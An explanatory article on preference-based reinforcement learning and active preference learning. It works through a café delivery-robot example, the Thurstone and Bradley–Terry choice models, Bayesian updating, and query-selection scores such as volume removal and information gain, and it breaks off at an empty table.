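# Inferring Utility Functions from Preference Queries: Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning and Active Preference Learning

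## What is a preference query, and what is it meant to reveal?

A preference query asks someone which of two or more options they prefer. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and decision analysis use the answers to estimate a utility function, which gives each option a number that is higher the more the person likes it. The rater, who answers the queries, is usually a human, though *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) cites successful work in which a vision-language model, a program that takes in images and text, supplied the answers.

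The method suits people who can judge an outcome but cannot specify it. A café owner, for example, might send out lunches with a small wheeled robot. A fast, straight course gets the food there hot but takes the robot very close to pedestrians, while giving everybody a wide berth makes lunch late. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, compared nine passing distances for a humanoid robot and found that comfort rose with distance. Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *No Need for Speed?*, concluded that designers must choose a delivery robot's speed and signalling distance carefully if passers-by are to react in time. The owner can watch recordings of two runs and know straight away which was better, but she cannot give an engineer a formula for that judgement.

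### What one answer reveals

Each recorded run is a trajectory, a sequence of states (where the robot was, how fast it was going, who was nearby) and the actions the robot took in them. The engineer decides in advance which properties of a run to measure. These properties are called features, written φ. The two features here are the minutes the run took and the seconds the robot spent within a metre of somebody. The weights, w, determine how much each feature counts. In the standard form, the utility of a run is the weighted sum of its features, w·φ.

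Suppose run A took 4 minutes, with 20 seconds close to people, and run B took 5 minutes, with 5 seconds close. Let d be the amount by which a minute of delay lowers the owner's utility, and c the amount by which a second of closeness lowers it, so the weights are −d and −c. Run A then has utility −4d − 20c, and run B has −5d − 5c. If she prefers B, 15c must exceed d, so a second of closeness matters more to her than 4 seconds of delay. Now the engineer shows her run C, which took 7 minutes and never came within a metre of anyone, and she still prefers B. So 5c is less than 2d, and a second of closeness matters less to her than 24 seconds of delay. From these two choices, the engineer knows the exchange rate between her two concerns to within a factor of six, and this rate is what the queries are meant to reveal.

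*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a delivery robot much like this one. The features are the length of the route and the distances covered on paving, grass, asphalt and concrete. In the user study, the target weights before rescaling were −1 for length, −0.1 each for paving and concrete, −2 for grass and −5 for asphalt. Twenty-five people compared pairs of routes, drawn as arrows on a map, and answered six queries per task. With CRED's query-generation method, the estimated utilities had a median correlation of 0.78 with the target. But the experimenters had told participants to avoid asphalt, so the study measures how well six answers recover an assigned utility function. It does not test whether people's own preferences about routes have this form.

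A robot in the street needs guidance at every step, and a single score for a finished run comes too late to provide it. A reward function scores each step. In the café owner's case, every second on the road lowers the reward by d/60, and every second within a metre of someone lowers it by a further c. The sum of these rewards over a trajectory is its return, and because both features are running totals, the return equals the utility of the whole run. (Many formulations, including that of Tung and colleagues, also discount later steps so that they count for less.) A policy is a rule that tells the robot which action to take in each state, for example to slow down when somebody steps out of a doorway. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return. Once the weights are set, a program can score runs that the owner has never watched, which Wirth, Akrour and colleagues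 (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, consider the main advantage of estimating a utility function. The disadvantage, they add, is that the policy inherits any errors in the estimate.

### Why ask for comparisons

Wirth and colleagues list four reasons why the obvious alternative, having an engineer write the reward function by hand, is hard. The designer may not know the trade-off between several objectives, as with the café owner. The reward often has to guide learning as well as define the goal, and these purposes conflict. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, seem to call for an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms can't handle, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. And a program may collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded when its camera registers no dirt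 can cover the dirt up. Comparisons directly address the unknown trade-off but help less with the vacuum robot's problem, because a policy can also exploit errors in an estimated utility function.

Raters could also give scores. In the trials of *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), ten participants each walked towards a robot and then rated their general comfort, the smoothness of the robot's movement, the distance it kept and its speed. A designer can learn from such ratings which aspect people disliked, but not how much smoothness would make up for a closer pass. Participants may also use the scale differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. Bıyık (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, adds that people find it hard to assign reward values even to behaviour in front of them.

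Wirth and colleagues are more cautious on this point. Ratings contain more information than comparisons, because one can derive comparisons from ratings but can't recover the ratings from those comparisons. However, they doubt that raters can convey the extra information reliably. They mention experiments by Kupcsik and colleagues in which a mixture of ratings and comparisons did better, and they ask for more tests with human subjects. The case for comparisons therefore rests on ease and reliability rather than the amount of information, since a choice between two clips carries at most one bit.

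The owner could also demonstrate the task by steering the robot by remote control, and a program could look for the reward function that would explain her driving. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning. She may lack the skill to do this, and Bıyık notes that people struggle to demonstrate on robots with many degrees of freedom. Wirth and colleagues add that because every trajectory comes from the expert, the learner gets no feedback on any other behaviour and cannot improve on what the expert showed it. Demonstrations can also be combined with preference queries. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, lets the user start from demonstrations where they exist and refine the estimate with queries.

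What the query compares also matters. An engineer might ask whether the robot should brake or swerve at a given spot, but to answer well, the owner would have to foresee everything that follows from each choice. Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the least demanding for the rater to compare, because she can see how each run turned out. But the algorithm must then work out which moments of a five-minute run led to her preference. The task is harder if the two runs begin in different situations, since the owner may be reacting to the crowd outside the station and not to the driving. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs.

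### When an ordering has a utility function

All this assumes that some assignment of numbers fits the owner's preferences. For a finite set of runs, such an assignment exists exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two runs, she prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If both hold, we can assign each run the number of runs it is at least as good as, and transitivity ensures that a preferred run gets a higher number. Wirth and colleagues mention only the absence of incomparable pairs as the condition, which is not enough. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has compared every pair, but A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's, which is impossible.

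People do produce such cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The first box beats the second on its red ball, the second beats the third on its green one, the third beats the first on its blue one, and the other colours tie in each comparison. Transitivity also fails in a more ordinary way that probably affects every rater. If a thousand cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, yet the first and the last are plainly different. Completeness can fail too, since some people cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A query that offers only "A" and "B" hides this kind of gap because the rater has to choose one.

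With infinitely many options, an ordinary utility function can't always represent preferences that are complete and transitive. Suppose the owner ranks clips by closeness and considers time only to break ties. If both quantities vary continuously, no ordinary utility function represents her preferences. This result, due to the economist Gérard Debreu, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*. For any finite collection of clips, such a function does exist, since a large enough weight on closeness gives the same ranking.

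Even a well-behaved ordering fixes only the order of the utilities, not their spacing. If the owner ranks B above A, and A above a dreadful run D, then the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Suppose one policy always produces A, and a riskier one produces B or D with equal chance. With the first set of utilities, both policies have an expected utility of 2. With the second, the riskier policy's expected utility rises to 50.5 while the other's stays at 2, so the same ranking can lead the robot to behave differently.

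Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how preferences over lotteries can determine the spacing between utilities. An experimenter offers the rater a choice between A for certain and a gamble that yields B with probability p and D otherwise, and varies p until she has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.8, and the utilities of D and B are set at 0 and 1, then A has utility 0.8. The result is an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary but differences can be meaningfully compared. This method requires stronger assumptions than completeness and transitivity. The typical robot query shows two finished runs and no gamble, so researchers have to infer the spacing partly from the assumption that utility is a weighted sum and partly from how often the rater's choices vary.

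The oldest idea in the subject is to derive a scale from inconsistent judgments. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that one person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He converted the proportion of "better" verdicts into distances on a scale, even for qualities that can't be physically measured, such as the excellence of handwriting. He later conceded in *The Measurement of Value* that the unit was "frankly subjective", but pointed out that the method still allows formal checks of consistency. Decision analysts later used questions about gambles to elicit utilities, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave conditions under which a person's total utility is a weighted sum of partial utilities, one for each aspect of the decision, which is close to w·φ. Preference-based reinforcement learning applied comparisons to behaviour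 that unfolds over time. Fürnkranz and colleagues gave it an early formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), and Wirth and colleagues surveyed the field five years later. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) covers the more scalable methods developed since.

### The loop and its assumptions

The procedure repeats three steps:

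1. The learner chooses a query.
2. The rater answers, and the learner records the answer.
3. The learner updates its estimate of the weights.

In the café example, the learner starts with every exchange rate possible. The first answer leaves only rates above 4 seconds of delay per second of closeness, and the second leaves only those below 24. A sensible third query would show two runs whose order flips at a rate near the middle of that range. Working systems keep a probability distribution over the weights. Tung and colleagues start with a uniform distribution. After each answer, they multiply the probability of every candidate w by the probability that a rater with those weights would have given that answer, and they stop after a fixed number of queries. In reinforcement learning, the program often also trains a new policy on the current estimate and draws the next clips from that policy.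 Some versions save computation by preparing several queries at once.

The updating makes sense only if the rater's utility function stays fixed. If her first answer and her fortieth come from different values of w, the answers have no single value to converge on. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) also assumes that, given the reward function, each answer is independent of the others. Passing moods don't always distort the comparison. Thurstone described a judge in a generous frame of mind who sees extra merit in both specimens at once, and an increase that both options share cancels out. But if an afternoon of complaints about cold soup makes the owner care more about speed until closing time, the effect doesn't cancel, because it favors the faster option.

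The learner also needs the right features. *APReL* takes the features as given and learns only their weights, which is why it can learn so much from a few answers. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) points out that designers typically code the features by hand, and that a model with poor features misses the user's preferences. If the café owner hates the rattle of the robot on cobblestones but noise isn't a feature, the learner can only attribute her answers to time or closeness. A feature can also have the wrong form. Neggers and colleagues measured a comfort curve shaped like an inverted Gaussian, which levels off as the robot passes farther away, whereas a utility that is linear in distance rises as much with the tenth metre as with the first.

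Finally, the learner needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer for a given utility function. The café arithmetic used the simplest one, which assumes the rater never makes a mistake, so a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights. The usual replacement is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the rater is more likely to choose the better option when its utility advantage is larger. A mistaken answer then makes the true weights less probable but doesn't eliminate them.

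## How does an answer become an estimate of the utility function?

Suppose first that the rater never makes a mistake. If she prefers run A to run B, then w·φ(A) > w·φ(B), or equivalently w·ψ > 0, where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B). The weights for which w·ψ = 0 form a line through the origin when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more. This boundary separates the weights that predict the answer A from those that predict B, so the learner can discard all the weights on one side after each answer.

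### Cutting the weight space

When the café owner chose run B over run A, the calculation used only the differences between them, which were one more minute on the road and 15 fewer seconds close to people. Choosing a 15-minute run with 105 close seconds over a 14-minute run with 120 would have made the same cut. Her second answer, for B over C, made another cut and left a wedge between two lines. Every pair of weights in the wedge fits both answers, and so far nothing favours one pair over another.

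The wedge has no outer edge, because doubling all the weights never changes a ranking. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* therefore limits the length of w to at most 1, so the weight space is a disc for two features and a ball for three. Every cut passes through the centre, so without other information about the weights, the first answer removes exactly half of the disc or ball, whichever two runs the rater saw.

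Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, apply the same idea to reward functions computed by neural networks, where the cuts are curved. They prove that no cut removes the true reward function if it was among the initial candidates and all the answers are true. As in the café example, one false answer removes it permanently, and contradictory answers can leave no candidates.

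They address this by processing answers in batches and counting how many each candidate explains. The engineer states in advance the largest share of a batch that could be false, and a candidate is removed only if it fails to explain more than that share. This protects the true reward function as long as the stated share is high enough, but a higher share also means that each batch removes fewer candidates. The count treats all mistakes alike, whether the rater confused two nearly identical runs or preferred a collision to a clean delivery. A probabilistic choice model can treat them differently.

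### Two models of error

Thurstone supposed that each specimen makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value S, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions vary normally, so does the difference between them, and the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = Φ( (S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) ).

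Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ_A and σ_B measure how much each impression varies, and r is the correlation between the two. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, r is zero and all impressions vary equally, so their common σ can serve as the unit of the scale. If a judge prefers A in 84% of trials, A is 1.41 units above B. At 69% the distance is 0.71 units, and at 50% it is zero.

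This procedure requires the judge to compare each pair often enough to produce a reliable proportion. The café owner sees most pairs only once, but that can be enough because the weighted sum uses the same few weights for every run, so the learner can pool her answers about different pairs.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most preference learning now uses in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had proposed an equivalent one for ranking chess players in the 1920s. It replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve:

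P(A over B) = exp(βU_A) / (exp(βU_A) + exp(βU_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ)).

U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two options, and β is the rationality coefficient. The log-odds of choosing A are β w·ψ, so raising β w·ψ by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The two models give nearly the same probabilities for close calls. In both, the probability of choosing the better option starts at 50% when the utilities are equal and rises gradually as the gap between them grows. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a utility advantage of 0.1 raises this probability to only 52.5%, and an advantage of 1 raises it to 73%. Mistakes on close calls are therefore common, and one such mistake barely changes the estimate. With suitable scaling, the two models' probabilities never differ by more than about 0.01, so telling the models apart would take a very large number of answers.

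The two models differ more over obvious choices, because the normal curve approaches certainty faster. When β w·ψ is 6, the Bradley–Terry model gives the rater about a 1 in 400 chance of choosing the worse option, and the matching normal model gives about 1 in 4,700. If a distracted owner taps the wrong button on an easy question, her answer will therefore distort the normal model's estimate more than the Bradley–Terry model's. Wrong answers can also distort the Bradley–Terry estimate. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment in which false answers at a rate of 10% reduced the performance of PEBBLE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on comparisons, by 20%.

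Both models also assume that the rater must choose one of the two options. Thurstone thought it probably not quite correct that a judge's verdict follows even the smallest difference in impressions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) added an "About Equal" button and a parameter δ for the smallest difference a rater can perceive. The probability of choosing A becomes 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ)), the formula for B replaces w·ψ with −w·ψ, and "About Equal" gets the remaining probability. At δ = 1, a rater facing two equally good options answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and chooses each option 27% of the time. An "About Equal" answer is also evidence about the weights, since it favours those close to the plane w·ψ = 0 over those far from it. The button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in the paper's simulations,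 though the simulated raters followed this same model.

### From prior and likelihood to posterior

Before the first answer, the learner has a prior p(w), a probability for each candidate set of weights. The probability that the weights are w and that the rater gives answer q to query Q is p(w) × P(q | Q, w). Once she has given the answer, the learner can drop every case in which she would have answered differently. Dividing what remains by its total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again:

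p(w | q) = p(w) P(q | Q, w) / Σ p(w′) P(q | Q, w′).

The sum runs over all candidates w′. With the answer fixed, P(q | Q, w) as a function of the weights is the likelihood, and the result is the posterior.

Suppose, for example, that the engineer scores each run for speed and for distance from pedestrians, and higher scores are better for both. He considers only three pairs of weights, all equally probable, and sets β to 1. Option A is fast but passes close to pedestrians, with features (4, 0), and option B is slow but stays far from them, with features (0, 4). The owner chooses A.

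| Weights (speed, distance) | Utility of A minus utility of B | Probability of answer A | Prior | Posterior after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.333 | 0.611 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −2.4 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.055 |

The new probability for the top row is 0.333 × 0.917 / 0.5, where 0.5 is the average probability of answer A across the three candidates. A candidate's probability rises if answer A is more likely under that candidate than on average. Under the balanced candidate, answer A has exactly the average probability, so that candidate's probability doesn't change.

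Suppose the owner then sees a different pair with the same feature differences and chooses the slower run. The cutting method would handle this poorly, because the first answer ruled out (0.2, 0.8) and this one rules out (0.8, 0.2). The posterior probabilities instead become 0.189, 0.621 and 0.189. If she cared much more about one feature than the other, she would probably have chosen the same way both times, so her inconsistency is evidence that the two features matter about equally to her.

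For a series of answers, the learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each answer. If the answers are independent given the weights, their order makes no difference. The learner can also use earlier answers to choose later queries without biasing the calculation. The rule for choosing queries depends only on what is already recorded, so it contributes the same factor for every candidate, and that factor cancels. But if the owner recognises a pair and repeats her earlier choice from memory, the calculation counts the same evidence twice.

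The prior can favor some candidates over others. Bıyık and colleagues base it on a demonstration, giving more probability to weights under which the demonstrated trajectory has a high utility. In simulations, one demonstration and ten queries produced an estimate as good as one that required 30 queries without a demonstration in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with a robot arm. With the arm, however, three demonstrations did worse than one, because good demonstrations were hard to produce and several poor ones concentrated the prior on the wrong weights.

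### What happens when β is wrong

The engineer had no particular reason to set β to 1. These are the posteriors after the same answer, A, with other values:

| Assumed β | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.430 | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.333 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.00005 |

At β = 4 the learner treats the rater as nearly infallible, so one answer nearly rules out (0.2, 0.8). Suppose those were the owner's weights, her true β is 1, and she chose A by mistake, as she does about 8% of the time on this query. With β = 1, the learner needs three correct answers in a row to make the true weights the most probable again. With β = 4 it needs thirteen, and the owner will probably make another mistake before then.

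More answers to queries like this one make the learner more certain of the wrong candidate, (0.5, 0.5). On average, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of that candidate over the true weights by about 1.1. The learner's model assumes a rater so reliable that she would hardly ever make mistakes unless she were nearly indifferent between speed and distance, so it treats her 8% error rate as evidence of near-indifference. If the engineer allowed any weights that add up to 1, the estimate would settle at about (0.43, 0.57).

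Setting β too low does less damage here. At β = 0.25, the evidence still favors the true weights over the balanced ones, but it accumulates about half as fast as it should. The damage is limited because there are only three candidates. If any weights that add up to 1 were allowed, the estimate would overshoot to (−0.7, 1.7), and the robot would treat speed as undesirable.

These errors arise because something other than the answers fixes the length of the weight vector w. In the choice model, β and w appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes no probability. If w can be any length and the prior does not depend on its length, a wrong β only rescales w and leaves every ranking unchanged. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* omits β from its formula, so a shorter w represents a less reliable rater, and the limit on w's length also limits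 how reliable any rater can be.

When the learner pools several sources, the ratio between their rationality coefficients matters even if the overall scale doesn't. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) uses one coefficient for demonstrations and another for comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe models with a separate coefficient β for each rater, so that answers from careful people count for more. They consider even this restrictive, because the same person may be reliable on some subjects and careless on others.

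### One estimate or a distribution

Instead of keeping a distribution, the learner could report the single w that makes the recorded answers most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate. If ψᵢ now stands for the features of the option the rater chose in query i minus those of the option she rejected, the quantity to maximise is

ℓ(w) = −Σ log(1 + exp(−β w·ψᵢ)).

As Liu and colleagues point out, this is logistic regression on feature differences, which any statistics package can fit.

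The fitting is dependable because the likelihood is log-concave in w, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. For one answer, write z for β w·ψ and p for the probability of the answer the rater gave. The second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to z is −p(1 − p), which is always negative. Since z is linear in w, the log-likelihood of each answer never curves upward in w, and neither does the sum over all answers. Gradient ascent therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, wherever it starts. A prior that is uniform over the ball is also log-concave, so the posterior is as well. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) also used a log-concave distribution over the weights. The argument depends on utility being linear in w, so log-concavity isn't guaranteed when a neural network represents the utility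 function.

Maximum likelihood has a weakness when there are few answers. If some w explains every answer, a longer w in the same direction makes them all more probable, so there is no finite best estimate. This happens with the café owner's first two answers. Limiting the length of w keeps the estimate finite by stopping it at the edge of the ball, but then the limit, rather than the answers, determines how consistent the rater appears to be.

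A single estimate also leaves out the remaining uncertainty about the weights. After the one answer in the three-candidate example, maximum likelihood selects (0.8, 0.2) and gives a 92% probability that the owner will choose A on a similar query. Averaging over the posterior gives 73%, because the balanced weights are still quite plausible. A robot deciding whether to pass close to someone needs the more cautious figure.

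The gap closes as answers accumulate. Liu and colleagues give the standard large-sample result that the estimate is approximately normal around the true weights, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers. How much each answer contributes depends on the same p(1 − p), so answers that were nearly certain in advance add little precision. The result also assumes that the choice model is correct, and Liu and colleagues warn that adaptively chosen queries and differences between raters complicate the inference.

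In practice, the choice between Bayesian learning and a single estimate often depends on the number of weights. The driving simulator used by Bıyık and colleagues has four features: position in the lane, speed, heading, and distance to other cars. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 features for each response in LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model from Meta. Bıyık acknowledges that Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, and that the usual alternative, training a neural network by gradient methods, generally yields only a single estimate.

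### Sampling from the posterior

Even four weights are too many for the sort of table that worked for three candidates. Trying twenty values of each weight would take 160,000 combinations, and with ten weights it would take about ten trillion. In the exact calculation, the sum in the denominator of the posterior becomes an integral over the ball, with no convenient formula. Programs therefore draw a few hundred or a few thousand samples of w in such a way that probable weights turn up more often. The usual method is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which in its basic form repeats these steps:

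1. Starting from the current w, propose a new one by taking a small random step.
2. Multiply prior by likelihood for the new weights, and divide by the same product for the current ones.
3. If this ratio is at least 1, move to the new weights. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
4. Record the current position and start again.

The denominator is the same for both sets of weights, so it cancels in step 2. In the three-candidate example, after answer A, the program always accepts a move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) and accepts the reverse move 55% of the time, which is 0.5 divided by 0.917. In a long run, the program visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. Successive samples resemble each other, so a short run can misrepresent the posterior. A log-concave posterior has a single peak, so the program can't get stuck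 at a lower one. For rewards that combined several people's preferences and could have several peaks, Bıyık found that multiple chains of samples represented the distribution better than one.

An average over the samples approximates each integral. The average of w estimates the weights, and the average choice probability predicts the next answer. In simulations, where the experimenter knows the true weights, Bıyık and colleagues also measure alignment, the average cosine of the angle between each sample and the true weights. Alignment equals 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true weights. If the owner's true weights were (0.8, 0.2), her one answer would raise alignment from 0.78 to 0.92.

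The program has to recompute the likelihood of every past answer at each sampling step, which takes time. To speed this up, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* replaces the logistic likelihood with min(1, exp(w·ψ)), where ψ is again the chosen option minus the rejected one. This function is also log-concave, but it isn't a true probability, since it assigns 1 to both answers when two options are equally good. It equals 1 for every candidate that agrees with the answer, however narrowly, and is lower only for those that disagree. In the three-candidate example, the posterior after answer A becomes 0.478, 0.478 and 0.043, so the balanced weights are now as probable as the speed-loving ones.

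## Which question teaches most about the weights?

The engineer can make 4,950 pairs of clips from 100 recorded runs, and the café owner will tire long before she has compared them all. He would learn nothing from many of them, either because the two runs are nearly the same or because one is so bad that anyone would choose the other. Active selection means choosing each pair based on the owner's earlier answers.

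Ideally, the engineer would plan the whole series in advance, with a first pair, a second pair for each possible answer to the first, and so on. A plan for three questions contains seven pairs (one, then two, then four), so there are about 7 × 10²⁵ possible plans. Working backwards from the last question avoids listing them all, but each extra question multiplies the work by 9,900. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Nir Ailon that finding the best adaptive sequence is in general NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

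Learners therefore choose queries greedily, scoring each possible query by the expected immediate benefit of its answer and asking the one with the highest score. Methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

### Volume removal

If a rater never makes mistakes, a good query cuts the remaining weight space in half, because either answer eliminates half of it. Sadigh and colleagues adapted this idea to raters who do make mistakes, and Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method at length.

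Under the Bradley–Terry model, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of the answer. The "volume" that remains is the sum of these products before the learner rescales them to add up to 1. In the earlier example with three candidate pairs of weights, answer A leaves 0.306, 0.167 and 0.028. These add up to 0.5, so the answer removes the other 0.5.

In general, answer q leaves a volume of P(q | Q), which is the probability of that answer averaged over the candidates, and removes the rest. Since the rater gives this answer with probability P(q | Q), the expected volume removed is

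V(Q) = Σ P(q | Q) (1 − P(q | Q)) = 1 − Σ P(q | Q)².

With two options this equals 2P(A)P(B), which is largest, at 0.5, when the learner considers both answers equally likely. Sadigh maximises the smaller of the two possible removals instead, but shows that this selects the same query.

The program estimates P(q | Q) from its posterior samples. The estimate varies smoothly with the query, so an optimiser can gradually adjust the steering and acceleration in two trajectories until the score stops rising. The program can therefore create a new pair of trajectories instead of choosing from existing recordings.

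This greedy rule is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it gets ln(1/ε) times as many queries. In 30 queries, for example, it removes at least 95% of what the best strategy could remove in 10. The proof uses a form of diminishing returns called adaptive submodularity, which here means that a query's expected removal never goes up after further answers. If the query's two possible answers would keep volumes a and b, its expected removal is 2ab/(a + b), which falls when a or b falls. Answers to other queries never increase a or b, so they never increase the expected removal.

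The guarantee ignores sampling errors and assumes the optimiser finds the best query each time, which it may not. Sadigh adds that if the available trajectories are poor, even the best query may remove very little. The theorem also assumes the logistic likelihood, whereas her algorithm updates the weights with a faster substitute, min(1, exp(w·ψ)).

She tested the method in a driving simulator with five features, which measured whether the car stayed on the road, kept to its lane, kept up its speed, pointed along the road and avoided another car. Each query fixed the starting positions and the other car's movements, and offered two courses for the rater's own car. A simulated rater answered according to hidden weights, and she measured success by how closely the posterior samples aligned with those weights.

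One baseline picked a traffic situation at random, drew two sets of weights from the current posterior and showed the best trajectory for each. The other applied volume removal to a fixed sample of queries instead of synthesising them. The full method came closer to the true weights than either baseline (both p < .0001). The first comparison is more impressive because that baseline already made some use of earlier answers. The advantage over the second baseline disappeared when the algorithms could choose feature differences directly instead of finding trajectories that the car could drive. A fixed sample can cover the space of five feature differences quite well, but covers the space of possible trajectories poorly.

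The thesis also includes a usability study in which each participant started from the same reference distribution over the weights, answered ten queries, and then rated trajectories on a seven-point scale. Participants preferred trajectories that were optimal for the learned weights to ones that were optimal for slightly or heavily altered versions of them. However, the learned weights were very similar for most participants, and Sadigh concluded that the study had not shown that people could personalise a car by answering queries. She blamed the features and the simulator, though the shared starting point and the small number of answers could also have made the weights similar. The study didn't compare volume removal with another selection rule, so it doesn't show whether volume removal chose good questions.

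A later experiment by Bıyık and colleagues also used volume removal with people, this time on a real robot arm. Fifteen participants trained the arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 queries. They thought the arm did the task better after the training with queries, and they preferred that system for future use. But they did not find it easier to train, and one had trouble understanding the purpose of the queries.

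### Two copies of the same clip

Volume removal gives high scores to queries whose answers are hard to predict. An answer may be hard to predict because the learner doesn't know the rater's weights, or because the rater has no reason to prefer either option. If the engineer shows the café owner the same clip twice, every candidate set of weights gives each answer a probability of 50%, so V = 0.5, the highest possible score.

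Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that this happens whatever the features or the posterior. With K options, the expected volume removed is at most 1 − 1/K, and K copies of one trajectory always reach that limit. This is because the answer probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal 1/K. Identical options make them equal under every w.

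The proof squares each candidate's answer probabilities and then averages them, while the sampled form that programs use averages first and then squares. Identical clips reach the maximum in both forms. In the sampled form, they tie with any other query whose answers are equally likely overall, such as the fast run A against the slow run B. In the proof's form, identical clips score 0.5 and that query scores 0.27.

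Each answer to the useless query halves the number attached to every candidate, so rescaling restores the previous posterior exactly. After ten such queries, the learner has removed 99.9% of the volume without learning anything. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the greedy guarantee is therefore little indication of how well a learner will do, because it applies to volume measured before rescaling.

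*Asking Easy Questions* attributes the practical success of volume removal to the difficulty of the optimisation. The score has many local maxima, and an optimiser usually gets stuck at one before it reaches a pair of identical clips. Sadigh's substitute likelihood may also have helped. If it also scores the queries, identical clips get a value of 1 for both answers and remove no volume.

Pairs that are almost identical are the more realistic problem. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a car must learn how fast its owner would like to merge, and every speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally probable. The question that cuts this range in half is whether she would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. It would be an excellent question for a rater who never made mistakes, but no human passenger could tell the two speeds apart.

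### Information gain

A better score has to separate the learner's ignorance from the rater's indecision. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 92% of the time has about 0.41 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The information gain of a query is the expected fall in the entropy of the weights:

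I(Q) = H(w) − Σ P(q | Q) H(w | q, Q).

In the three-candidate example, the prior entropy is 1.58 bits. After either answer to A versus B, the posterior entropy is 1.19 bits. The query therefore gives 0.39 bits of information about the weights.

The same number can also be calculated from the answers instead of the weights. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | q, Q) / P(w) = P(q | Q, w) / P(q | Q).

Information gain is the expected logarithm of this ratio, and taking the logarithm of the right side gives

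I(Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, w)],

where E is the average over the posterior. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights, which is the rater's own uncertainty. For A versus B, the learner's uncertainty is 1 bit. The rater's is 0.41 bits if she strongly favours speed or distance and 1 bit if she weighs them equally, for an average of 0.61, and subtracting this from 1 gives 0.39 again. The second form needs only the choice probabilities at each posterior sample, which volume removal also needs, so the two scores take about the same amount of computation.

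In 2011, Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed the same subtraction in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, because a query scores well when each candidate gives one answer a high probability but that answer differs between candidates. Xie and colleagues also select queries by disagreement.

Here are both scores for four queries, with the same three candidates and β = 1. The bracketed numbers are an option's scores for speed and for distance from pedestrians.

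| Query | Volume removed | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Rater's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
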